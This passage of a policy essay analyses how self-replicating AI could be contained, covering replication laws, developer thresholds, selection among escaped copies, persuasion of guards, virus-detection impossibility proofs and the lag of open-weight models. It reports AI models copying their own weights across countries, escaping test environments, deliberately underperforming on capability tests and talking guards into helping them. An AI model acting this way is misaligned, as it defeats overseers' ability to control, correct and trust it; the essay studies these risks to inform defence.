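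The governor negotiated changes and signed the amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley). The amendment adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It also dropped the duty to hold back dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

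A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would remove the injury condition. Its July text classifies any unauthorised removal of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control, as a critical safety incident. The bill also provides for licensed independent organisations to assess the largest developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, it would require a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment.

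The available evidence suggests that such a broad rule would not overwhelm officials with reports of serious cases, since Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. Minor escapes may be much more common, but a short form would be enough for those. Reports of harmless escapes are also the most useful for containment, because they arrive while there are still few copies to remove.

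| Text | Is it binding? | Who checks | If a model copies its weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing statement | No | Nobody | It crosses the red line, unless people approved and helped |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No | Nobody; the organisers suggest an international body | Its example would ban a system able to do this without authorisation |
| European Commission code | Voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding | AI Office, with outside evaluators for many models | First report within 5 days |
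| State of California SB 53 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | No report, unless it deceived its developer as described above |
| New York State Senate RAISE amendment | From 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services, attorney general | Same as California |
| U.S. House of Representatives FRONTIER Act | No, only a bill in July 2026 | Commerce Department, licensed assessors | Report required |

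The reporting deadlines also leave time for a rogue population to grow. When an incident does qualify, a developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A population that started from a single copy and doubled every day would reach 8 copies after 72 hours and about 33,000 after 15 days. Zhou and Freeman expected slower growth on household devices, but even a population that doubled every three days would reach 32 copies by California's 15-day deadline.

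The size threshold leaves out some models that have already copied themselves. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. To reach 10²⁶ operations, a model with 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen3.6-27B, would have to train on about 617 trillion tokens, some 40 times the 15 trillion in the earlier example. Qwen3.6-27B is therefore very likely exempt in both states. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that smaller or less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A threshold based on tested ability to replicate would cover these models, but developers would have to train and test a model before knowing whether the law applied.

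### Developers' own thresholds

The state laws require large developers to follow their own published plans, so the laws' effect depends partly on what those plans contain. Replication has become less important in at least two of them, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so the result of a replication test no longer decides whether a model can be released.

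These changes are reasonable in some respects. A system that copies itself does little harm if it can't do anything dangerous afterwards, and a model good enough to survive on its own would probably cross a company's thresholds for hacking or automated research first. But the Palisade results weaken that case, because a model with only 27 billion parameters copied its own weights in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. Large numbers of mediocre copies could also do damage that a test of one system would miss. Keeping replication as an extra trigger would add very little burden for a developer if the other thresholds do come first, and it would be useful if they don't.

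The state laws would let a developer remove such a trigger without anyone's permission, as long as it published the new plan and a justification within 30 days. From then on, the attorney general could hold the developer only to the weaker plan.

### Copying with people's help

Even a well-enforced ban on copying without human approval would miss much of the reproduction described so far.

The ban on **copying weights** works best when a closed model escapes from its developer. The EU code defines an escape as the removal of weights or "associated assets" from secure storage, which doesn't fit an agent that downloads weights from a public website, as some agents did in the Palisade tests. The ban also doesn't prevent a person from approving a copy and then losing track of it. If that copy makes ten more, it is unclear whether the original approval covers them. The simplest fix would be to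 require fresh approval for each new copy outside the operator's own systems.

**Copying agent files** moves only text files, so a rule about weights doesn't apply. The Beijing wording might apply if the agent counts as the system "itself". But users approve such copies for ordinary reasons, such as having a second agent to share the work, and banning them all would be excessive. It would be more sensible to let people host copies as long as someone remains responsible for them.

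A persona that people spread falls outside the ban because people do the copying. The closest provision is the EU code's fourth mandatory risk, harmful manipulation, but it covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that wins over one lonely user at a time fits this poorly, especially if nobody designed it to do so. Extending a replication ban to people who share prompts would restrict a lot of harmless speech. Lawmakers could more easily require developers to test whether their models encourage users to spread or preserve them, and to publish the results.

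**Successor systems** are harder to regulate. The Beijing statement covers new systems as well as exact copies, and the EU code counts a model's ability to create or improve AI systems autonomously as a possible source of loss of control. But a company's managers approve each new model and its engineers help to build it, so the Beijing condition is met even if the old model wrote most of the code or persuaded the managers to approve the new one.

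Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard when the people giving it don't know what they are passing on. A stronger rule would require developers to disclose what the old model contributed to the new one's training data, code and tests, and require an outside auditor to check the new model for inherited traits before release. The rule would still allow succession, but it would give the people approving a new model some way of knowing what they were approving.

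## Is containment stable in the long run?

Containment might work for years and still eventually fail. Escaped copies could adapt to every method of removal, competition could push developers to weaken their safeguards, and a clever enough system could persuade its guards to help it. Mathematicians have also proved that no test can recognise every dangerous program. Failure isn't certain for today's systems, but several of these arguments are much harder to answer for a system far more capable than humans.

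### Selection among copies

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. These conditions don't require genes or even exact copying, so a population of AI agents could easily meet them.

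Takedowns add to this selection because the copies that are hardest to remove survive them. The effect can be fast. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a trait that makes it leave twice as many copies as the others. The ratio of copies with the trait to those without it doubles every generation, so after ten generations they make up about half the population. Hendrycks writes that several AI generations might pass in a few minutes. The copies don't need to intend any of this. He calls an AI system "selfish" if its behaviour spreads it at others' expense, and compares it to a parasitic fluke that hijacks ants without intending anything.

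Some experimental evidence supports this. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that a language model can reproduce with inherited variation and that selection improves how well it copies itself. But most mutations were lethal, and because the test environment ran and trained the models, the models never had to find a computer or hide from anyone. Agent files may evolve more easily. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that they can change a great deal and still work, though the underlying model limits how capable the agents can become.

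In April 2026 the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary announced a paper by its researchers and others warning that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, the researchers think such systems could diverge from human goals long before AI matches people at every task. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes restricting replication and changing the selection pressures so that deceptive systems do worse.

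Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Nobody chooses which wild animals breed, but people with some foresight choose which AI systems to keep, and they can select for obedience, as breeders of domestic animals do. Developers also redesign systems wholesale and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even ruthless competition between AI products need not produce selfish ones.

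Hendrycks's own example of web browsers supports them. Browsers competed hard, and the successful ones gained tabs and pop-up blockers while users abandoned Internet Explorer. But he also cites social media, where competition rewarded products that hold people's attention even when this harms them. Breeders can likewise select for traits they don't want.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this problem mathematically. If people control which AI systems get copied, strong enough penalties can make good behaviour an advantage even when it would otherwise reduce how often a system is copied. But a system might instead learn to look well behaved, or find a way to replicate outside human control. Suppose that good behaviour reduces a system's copies by 10%, and that failing an inspection halves them. Good behaviour is then an advantage only if inspections catch more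 than one offender in five.

The breeding argument doesn't apply to escaped copies, because nobody chooses which of them reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and agree that superintelligent systems, those far more intelligent than any human, would be a grave danger if they were "going feral" and reproducing without supervision. Boudry doesn't think this is close. He makes that case for general readers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and the bibliography of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists an article in which he calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat". Yet he takes selection more seriously than the rival argument that any intelligent system will try to survive because survival helps with almost any goal. He calls that argument weak and speculative in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He and Hendrycks therefore disagree mainly about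 whether AI systems will start reproducing on their own, and both have reason to want containment.

A less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer. A copy that can work out how to avoid a takedown doesn't need a lucky mutation, and if copies share such discoveries, they can all improve at once.

A better reply is that defenders can keep the escaped population too small to evolve much. If R is below 1, a population that starts with N copies will total N/(1 − R) copies, including the original ones, before it dies out. With 100 copies at the start and an R of 0.8, the total is 500. If one copy in 10,000 has a change that raises its own R above 1, there is about a 5% chance that such a change will occur before the population dies out. With 100,000 copies at the start, the total is 500,000, and defenders should expect about 50 such changes.

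### AI on both sides

Defenders would have AI systems too, and far more computing power to run them on. Suppose escaped copies hold 0.1% of the world's GPUs, and defenders devote 1% to finding software flaws before the copies do. If every GPU is equally good at this, the defenders will find about 91 of every 100 flaws first. If they devote 10%, they will find about 99 of every 100 first.

Even when defenders find a flaw first, the owners of the affected machines still have to install the repair, and many never do, as Conficker showed. Defenders must also obey the law, which usually bars a security company from breaking into a neglected router, even to remove a rogue copy that broke in.

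Another difficulty is that a cleaned program can catch the virus again while the system is running. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen, who pioneered the formal study of computer viruses, pointed this out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He thought removal would probably fail unless it spread faster than the virus or defenders interrupted some services, for example by disconnecting one group of users, cleaning their machines and then moving on to the next group. He also recommended using a variety of defences, because any single detection method can be evaded by some virus.

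Cohen expected viruses and defences to evolve together, with an unclear result in all but the simplest cases. Defenders have more computing power, which probably favours them for now, provided that they use it. They can also change the environment for every copy at once, for instance by altering a widely used program.

The defenders' advantage would be less certain if the most capable system in the world escaped. Its developer would still have the original and more hardware to run it on, so the defenders' AI would be at least as capable as the escaped copy. But the original might share whatever tendency led the copy to escape, and defenders would be giving it wide access to other people's machines.

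### Competition between developers

Competition could also lead developers to weaken their own safeguards. A developer gains customers by giving its agents more freedom and releasing models sooner, and one that refuses may lose them to its competitors. Hendrycks expects companies to give agents access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform one told never to break it, because it has more options. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also predicts that people will build an ecosystem of competing AI systems that may be difficult to control in the long run.

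This can happen even if nobody is reckless. Suppose looser safeguards save a developer $200 million a year but raise the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The added expected damage is $1 billion a year, so society loses overall. But if the developer is worth $10 billion, it can't pay more than that in compensation, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It comes out ahead even if the courts hold it fully responsible.

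Boudry and Friederich answer that a competitive market differs from blind selection, and they draw comparisons with aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers avoid an airline that crashes, so competition can reward safety. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because everyone knows which airline's plane has crashed, while the victims of a rogue copy may never learn which company's model attacked them and may not be that company's customers.

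Rules could supply the missing incentive. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, looser safeguards would raise its premium by about $1 billion a year, so it would do better to keep them tight. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop the competition that drives selection, though he says it would have to be unprecedented. Developers sometimes accept delays without being required to, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training for two weeks. But that followed a serious incident, and a short pause is much easier to accept than a permanent disadvantage.

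### Guards who can be persuaded

In 1993 the American writer Vernor Vinge argued that confinement would not hold a mind that thinks much faster than its guards, because it could eventually talk its way out. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called limits on what a system can do "capability control" and treated them as a temporary measure. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists the main forms of capability control: confining the system, controlling its rewards, giving it inferior hardware or data, and setting triggers that shut it down. People remain in charge of all of these, and a system that understands people well can keep looking for one who will help it. Bostrom's other approach was to give the system goals that people would not need to guard against.

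The guards can limit what the system can say to them. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow only yes-or-no answers. At 20 answers a day, a system would need about 55 years to send out the 50 kilobytes in a typical set of agent files. But it could do serious harm with a single false answer, such as by telling engineers that an unsafe design is safe. The restriction would also make the system far less useful.

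Adding guards helps only if they don't all fall for the same argument. If each of five guards has a 10% chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, all five will give in about once in 100,000 attempts. But if any argument that persuades one guard persuades them all, all five will give in about once in ten attempts. Giving the guards different information would make their decisions more independent.

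There is evidence that such limits work for current systems. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI did no better than coached debaters once the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. But hardly anyone talks to AI under such limits. Experiments with weaker systems can't show that the limits would hold for a system far beyond human ability, and testing them on that system would mean taking the risk the limits are supposed to prevent.

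### A guard that can never fail

If containment has even a small fixed chance of failing each year, it will eventually fail, because a single escape is enough to end it.

But the chance of failure could change over time. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the yearly chances would add up to less than 2%, and containment would probably never fail. Better security and more experience could lower the chance each year, but more capable AI systems would raise it. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

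An escape also need not be permanent. If R is below 1, the escaped population dies out. Even if R is above 1, a single copy may be removed before it reproduces. If copies appear and disappear independently at constant rates, a population started by one copy dies out with probability 1/R, which is 80% for an R of 1.25. That does not make repeated escapes tolerable, because after ten of them at that R, the chance that at least one population would survive is about 89%. A leak of the weights themselves is harder to recover from.

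Defenders therefore have to keep working, though they don't have to be perfect, and success can make it harder to keep up the effort. Hendrycks expects companies to remove human checks after months or years in which no correction was needed. Defenders could neglect a rogue population that seemed to be under control, as happened with Conficker.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Cohen proved in 1984 that no program can correctly identify every virus. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. The proof goes as follows:

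1. Suppose a detector can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Imagine a program that runs this detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the detector's answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
4. If the answer is "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is one.
5. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

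The same reasoning applies to programs that copy themselves to other computers, so no general test can identify every self-replicating AI system either.

This doesn't rule out a detector that is right about nearly all the programs people actually run. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs. It could avoid missing any virus by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Cohen himself suggested accepting some errors of both kinds to catch most viruses.

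The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state, but there are too many to check in practice. A machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81 digits).

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the reasoning to superintelligence using Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

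1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether running a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and imagine a second program that runs T in isolation and harms people only if T stops.
3. The second program is harmful exactly when T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

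This applies to a superintelligence on the assumption that it must be able to run any program on any input. A perfect checker would then have to judge every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they define containment. Under their definition, a control strategy must stop the system from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and let it act otherwise. A sealed room that could securely hold a superintelligence would not qualify, because it would also block harmless actions. The proof therefore rules out a strategy that perfectly blocks only harmful actions, but it does not rule out such a room. They accept that approximate solutions remain possible, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero.

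In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge also objected that developers don't need to judge every possible program, only the one they intend to run. Similarly, no general procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Developers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs and is written to be easier to check.

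Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that formal checking works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but their proof does not establish this claim about usefulness. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, avoid the problem in another way. They assess a program's security risk instead of asking whether it is a virus, and software can decide that risk for a large class of behaviours.

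CSER's advice doesn't fit the systems people build now. Nobody can inspect a language model's weights and reliably predict what it will do, and many agents can run any command they write. But the software around a model can be simple enough to check. A gateway that lets an agent contact only three approved addresses works the same way whatever the agent intends. The agent might still misuse those addresses, so someone has to choose them carefully.

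Cohen's 1987 paper describes such restrictions more generally. A virus can spread widely only if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and recipients can run it as a program. Removing any one of these conditions limits the spread. Cohen considered ending all sharing the only provably safe policy, but he thought it unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. He saw more promise in limiting how far information can travel. For example, a system could count how many times a file had passed between users and refuse to use it beyond a set number.

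A similar rule might work for AI agents, which can treat any text they read as an instruction. A company could let its agents act on messages they write to one another but not on messages they forward. This would slow the spread of harmful instructions but also prevent some useful collaboration. Cohen warned that imprecise rules of this kind tend to make a system less usable over time, and a company under competitive pressure might then be tempted to drop them.

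### What changes with capability

A superintelligence would strengthen some of these arguments far more than others.

| Consideration | Systems of roughly today's ability | Systems far beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among copies | Matters if copies can survive without help | Matters less, because copies could redesign themselves |
| Competition | Already puts pressure on safeguards | Probably stronger, because the rewards are greater |
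| Persuasion | Short answers and separate guards should help a lot | Nobody can safely test whether they would help |
| The need never to fail | Defenders can probably recover from most escapes | The first escape might be final |
| Impossibility proofs | Rule out a perfect test | Rule out the same thing, but useful restrictions are harder to design |
| Defenders' computing power | A large advantage | An advantage only if their own AI is capable enough and they can trust it |

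A developer may not know when it has moved from one column to the other. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no general test can decide whether a program is superintelligent, for the same reason that none can decide whether it is harmful. People can still test a particular system for either property, and researchers can already measure how well a model persuades people or breaks into computers. But a system that benefited from seeming less capable might do badly on purpose. Developers would therefore have to tighten containment before the tests clearly showed a need for it, and accept the drawbacks of doing so even if their competitors did not.

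## How much time could containment buy?

Guarding the leading developers' weights delays the spread of their capabilities by about four to seven months, because open-weight models took roughly that long to catch up with closed ones in 2026. Containment is already too late for weaker models, since anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in the Palisade tests. Delaying the spread of more capable systems by years would require governments to limit the publication of models, control the chips that run them, or agree to halt training.

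### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

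Hacking skill bears more directly on whether a copy can spread. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

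These figures don't show a steady trend. Epoch found that the lag grew slightly, while AISI found that it shrank. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Individual releases vary even more, so a defender who counted on six months might get only two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, only 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. For Amazon's Ergo, which followed in December, the lag was 175 days.

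Open models may also be further behind than most of these figures suggest. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the testers rely on outside hosts that may run the open models badly. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so outside hosting doesn't explain its result.

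The lag limits how long any measure that covers only the leading developers can work. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, another developer will probably publish a model with the same ability between May and August. Perfect security at the leading companies would not prevent this, because the other developer would not need to steal the original model.

Something close to this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, also had strong abilities of this kind. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable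 open-weight model at hacking.

Better security at the leading companies could lengthen the lag if open developers depend on their models. An advisory from American security agencies alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla calls the claim "asserted, and unshown" in a report on open AI. If the claim is true, stopping customers from collecting a model's answers on a large scale would lengthen the lag more than securing its weights.

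### From the data centre to a single GPU

People who can download a model can't necessarily run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla describes for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips. A rogue copy would need something like a small data centre, which a cloud host or an electricity supplier might notice. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model on a common index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below.

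This gives defenders some more time, but probably not much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the best models from a year or less earlier. Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models on household devices is consistent with this. So if a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, by the following January someone may be able to run a model with the same ability on hardware hidden in a spare room.

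Prices have also fallen quickly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that performance comparable to GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now. That is a 50-fold fall, or a halving about every six months. At that rate, the rent on the installation Wijk imagined would fall from $115,000 a month to about $2,300 after three years. Prices are only a rough guide to hardware needs, because competition between sellers lowers them too.

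### A different clock for each route

The lag matters most for copying weights. It matters less for the other routes, and for two of them it barely matters at all.

| Route | What would end the delay | How long it might last if only the leading developers act |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | An equally capable open-weight model, then one small enough to hide | 4 to 7 months; about a year for a single GPU |
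| Copying agent files | An open-weight model that can keep an agent going | 4 to 7 months for closing accounts; longer if hosts keep R below 1 |
| Spread of a persona by people | A developer whose model readily plays the character | No fixed limit |
| Successor systems | The next model | Two or three months between releases |

An agent that copies only its text files needs a model good enough to run it for long periods. *Personality Self-Replicators* reported that only the most sophisticated models were good enough in early 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open models should have reached that level around the second half of the year. The companies that sell access to closed models have therefore probably lost much of their power to stop such agents. Hosts and payment services could still suppress the agents for as long as they keep up the effort.

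The spiral personas were limited by how readily models adopted them, not by how capable the models were. Almost all of the personas came from GPT-4o when they appeared in 2025, even though the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 had overtaken it on Epoch's capabilities index in December 2024. Another company could release a model with the same tendency next month, by accident or because customers want it, or nobody might do so for years.

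Developers have the least time to stop a model from passing its traits to its successors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, about ten weeks apart, according to Epoch's list of release dates. At that pace, if an audit for inherited traits took six months, the developer would have released two more models before the audit finished. Guarding weights doesn't solve this problem, so the developer has to audit faster or release models less often.

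### The odds over five years

Suppose that nobody publishes a dangerous model, and that its weights stay with a few companies and governments. How long could they keep it contained? If each holder has the same chance p of an escape in any year, and escapes are independent, the chance of getting through without one is

(1 − p)ᴴ

where H is the total number of holder-years. Ten holders over five years make 50 holder-years. If the number of holders starts at ten and doubles every year, the total is 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160, or 310. The inputs in the table are invented.

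| Holders | Yearly chance of escape, each | Chance of no escape in five years | Time until an escape becomes more likely than not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3% | 22% | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 0.5% | 78% | 14 years |
| 10, doubling every year | 0.5% | 21% | 3.9 years |

Making each organisation that holds dangerous weights six times safer raises the chance that containment succeeds from 22% to 78%, but growth in the number of holders then cancels all of the gain. Such growth is plausible because each fall in cost lets more organisations train a model of the same ability. Good security therefore makes containment last much longer if something also limits the number of holders.

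The model leaves out several things that could greatly change the answer. Real failures are often correlated, since many developers use the same cloud companies, contractors and software. If all ten holders in the first row could only fail together, the chance of no escape in five years would be 86%, but a single failure would release ten AI models at once. The model also keeps p constant, although security may improve and more capable systems may be better at escaping.

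The table's most important omission is recovery after an escape. At an R of 1.25, a population that starts from one copy has an 80% chance of dying out by itself. If that applied to every escape in the first row, the chance of avoiding a lasting population for five years would be 74% instead of 22%. Quick removal can do nearly as much as making every holder six times safer. It wouldn't help if a person stole the weights and kept them, because that person could start again after every failure.

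### What a longer delay would take

Restrictions on open release would directly lengthen the lag. If every developer waited a year before publishing weights, the four to seven months would become 16 to 19. But a single capable developer could shorten the delay by releasing sooner. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the frontier and the best American one about six. An American ban on open release would therefore not have changed when the public could download a model of a given ability, while a Chinese ban would have delayed it by about three months. To be effective, a ban would have to cover both countries, and probably others.

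No such restriction is imminent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently does not yet cover open ones. Restrictions would also have drawbacks. AISI notes that open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and keep using it without fear that a provider will withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

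Chip controls would take effect after a model is public. If governments could find every installation of 64 or more large GPUs but nothing smaller, they could prevent rogue use of a model like Kimi K3 until an equally capable one could run on less hardware. If hardware needs halved every six months or so, as prices have, getting from 64 GPUs to one would take a little over three years. Epoch's finding about consumer GPUs suggests a year or less. Chip controls might therefore contain a given level of ability for one to three years, but only if governments can find the large installations.

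An international halt would be the most far-reaching measure, because it would also cover successor systems. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in registered, monitored facilities. The agreement would also ban research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to verify.

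These limits are strict. The training limit is about a twentieth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Sixteen H100s, each sustaining roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about five years to reach it. But a secret site with 1,600 of them could reach it in under three weeks while drawing only about a megawatt. Inspectors would have to find sites of that size in countries that might not want them found.

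The halt would mainly delay the appearance of stronger replicators. It would not contain the models that already exist, because the agreement can't recall downloaded files, and 16 unregistered H100s could run 16 copies of Qwen3.6-27B.

MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that better methods could weaken the limits. The ban on research is meant to address the second problem, but it is perhaps the hardest part to defend. Inspectors can count chips, but enforcing this ban would require them to monitor what scientists work on, and a badly drafted ban could stop useful and harmless research. The agreement would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. If it collapsed, developers might use accumulated chips and ideas to catch up quickly, which would erase some of the time gained.

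### Is the time worth having?

People who want more time mostly hope to use it to strengthen defences and do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. There is some evidence that even a few months can help. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A few months could matter just as much for developers' own security. Anthropic's target date for stronger security falls some months after the earliest point at which it thinks AI could automate research on a large scale. If that capability arrived six months later, the safeguards meant for it could already be in place.

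After a vulnerability is found, the fix still has to reach users. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix can therefore help attackers until users install it. Extra time is most useful to organisations that install updates automatically, and much less useful to owners like those who left Conficker running for years.

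Time can also be wasted if nobody has a good plan for it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test the model and strengthen its controls. In simulated tests that Fasano and colleagues ran in September, simple techniques still got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Stronger safeguards might not have lasted either once people had the weights. Z.ai would probably have used the two weeks better by giving defenders early access. A developer that delays a release should therefore decide beforehand which work has to be finished before release, and extend the delay if it isn't.

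Others think the threat doesn't justify the harm that delay would do. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, since open models probably help defenders with skilled staff, such as Hugging Face, more than they help a hospital with old equipment.

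Whether restricting open release is worth the cost depends mostly on how much damage an escape would do. Suppose a year's restriction cost users $20 billion. To justify that cost, it would have to make a $1 trillion catastrophe at least two percentage points less likely. If the worst plausible result were $50 billion of fraud and clean-up, it would have to reduce the chance by at least 40 points. Segerie's critics, who expect escaped systems to fall behind and remain marginal, would choose something like the $50 billion figure. Better measurements of the lag can't settle this disagreement about damage.

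A less obvious argument against delay is that a weak outbreak now might prepare the world for a stronger one later. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, imagines this in a variation on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. In his version, developers build the first model that can survive on its own by early 2026, and rogue copies begin to spread about six months later, once an open model is good enough. There are 100,000 copies by November and about a million the following spring. Governments tighten identity checks on cloud customers, but many copies get around them. The constant crises sustain the political will to cooperate. When a much more capable system escapes in October 2027, the United States and China respond together, and the conflict ends in a negotiated settlement.

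The scenario is not evidence that an outbreak would go this way, and there has been no public sign of the wave it placed in mid-2026. Governments might just as easily get used to a steady level of rogue activity, as internet providers did with Conficker, while people suffered the damage. Near misses can also serve as warnings, with much less harm. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training and tightened its isolation, even though no rogue population had formed.
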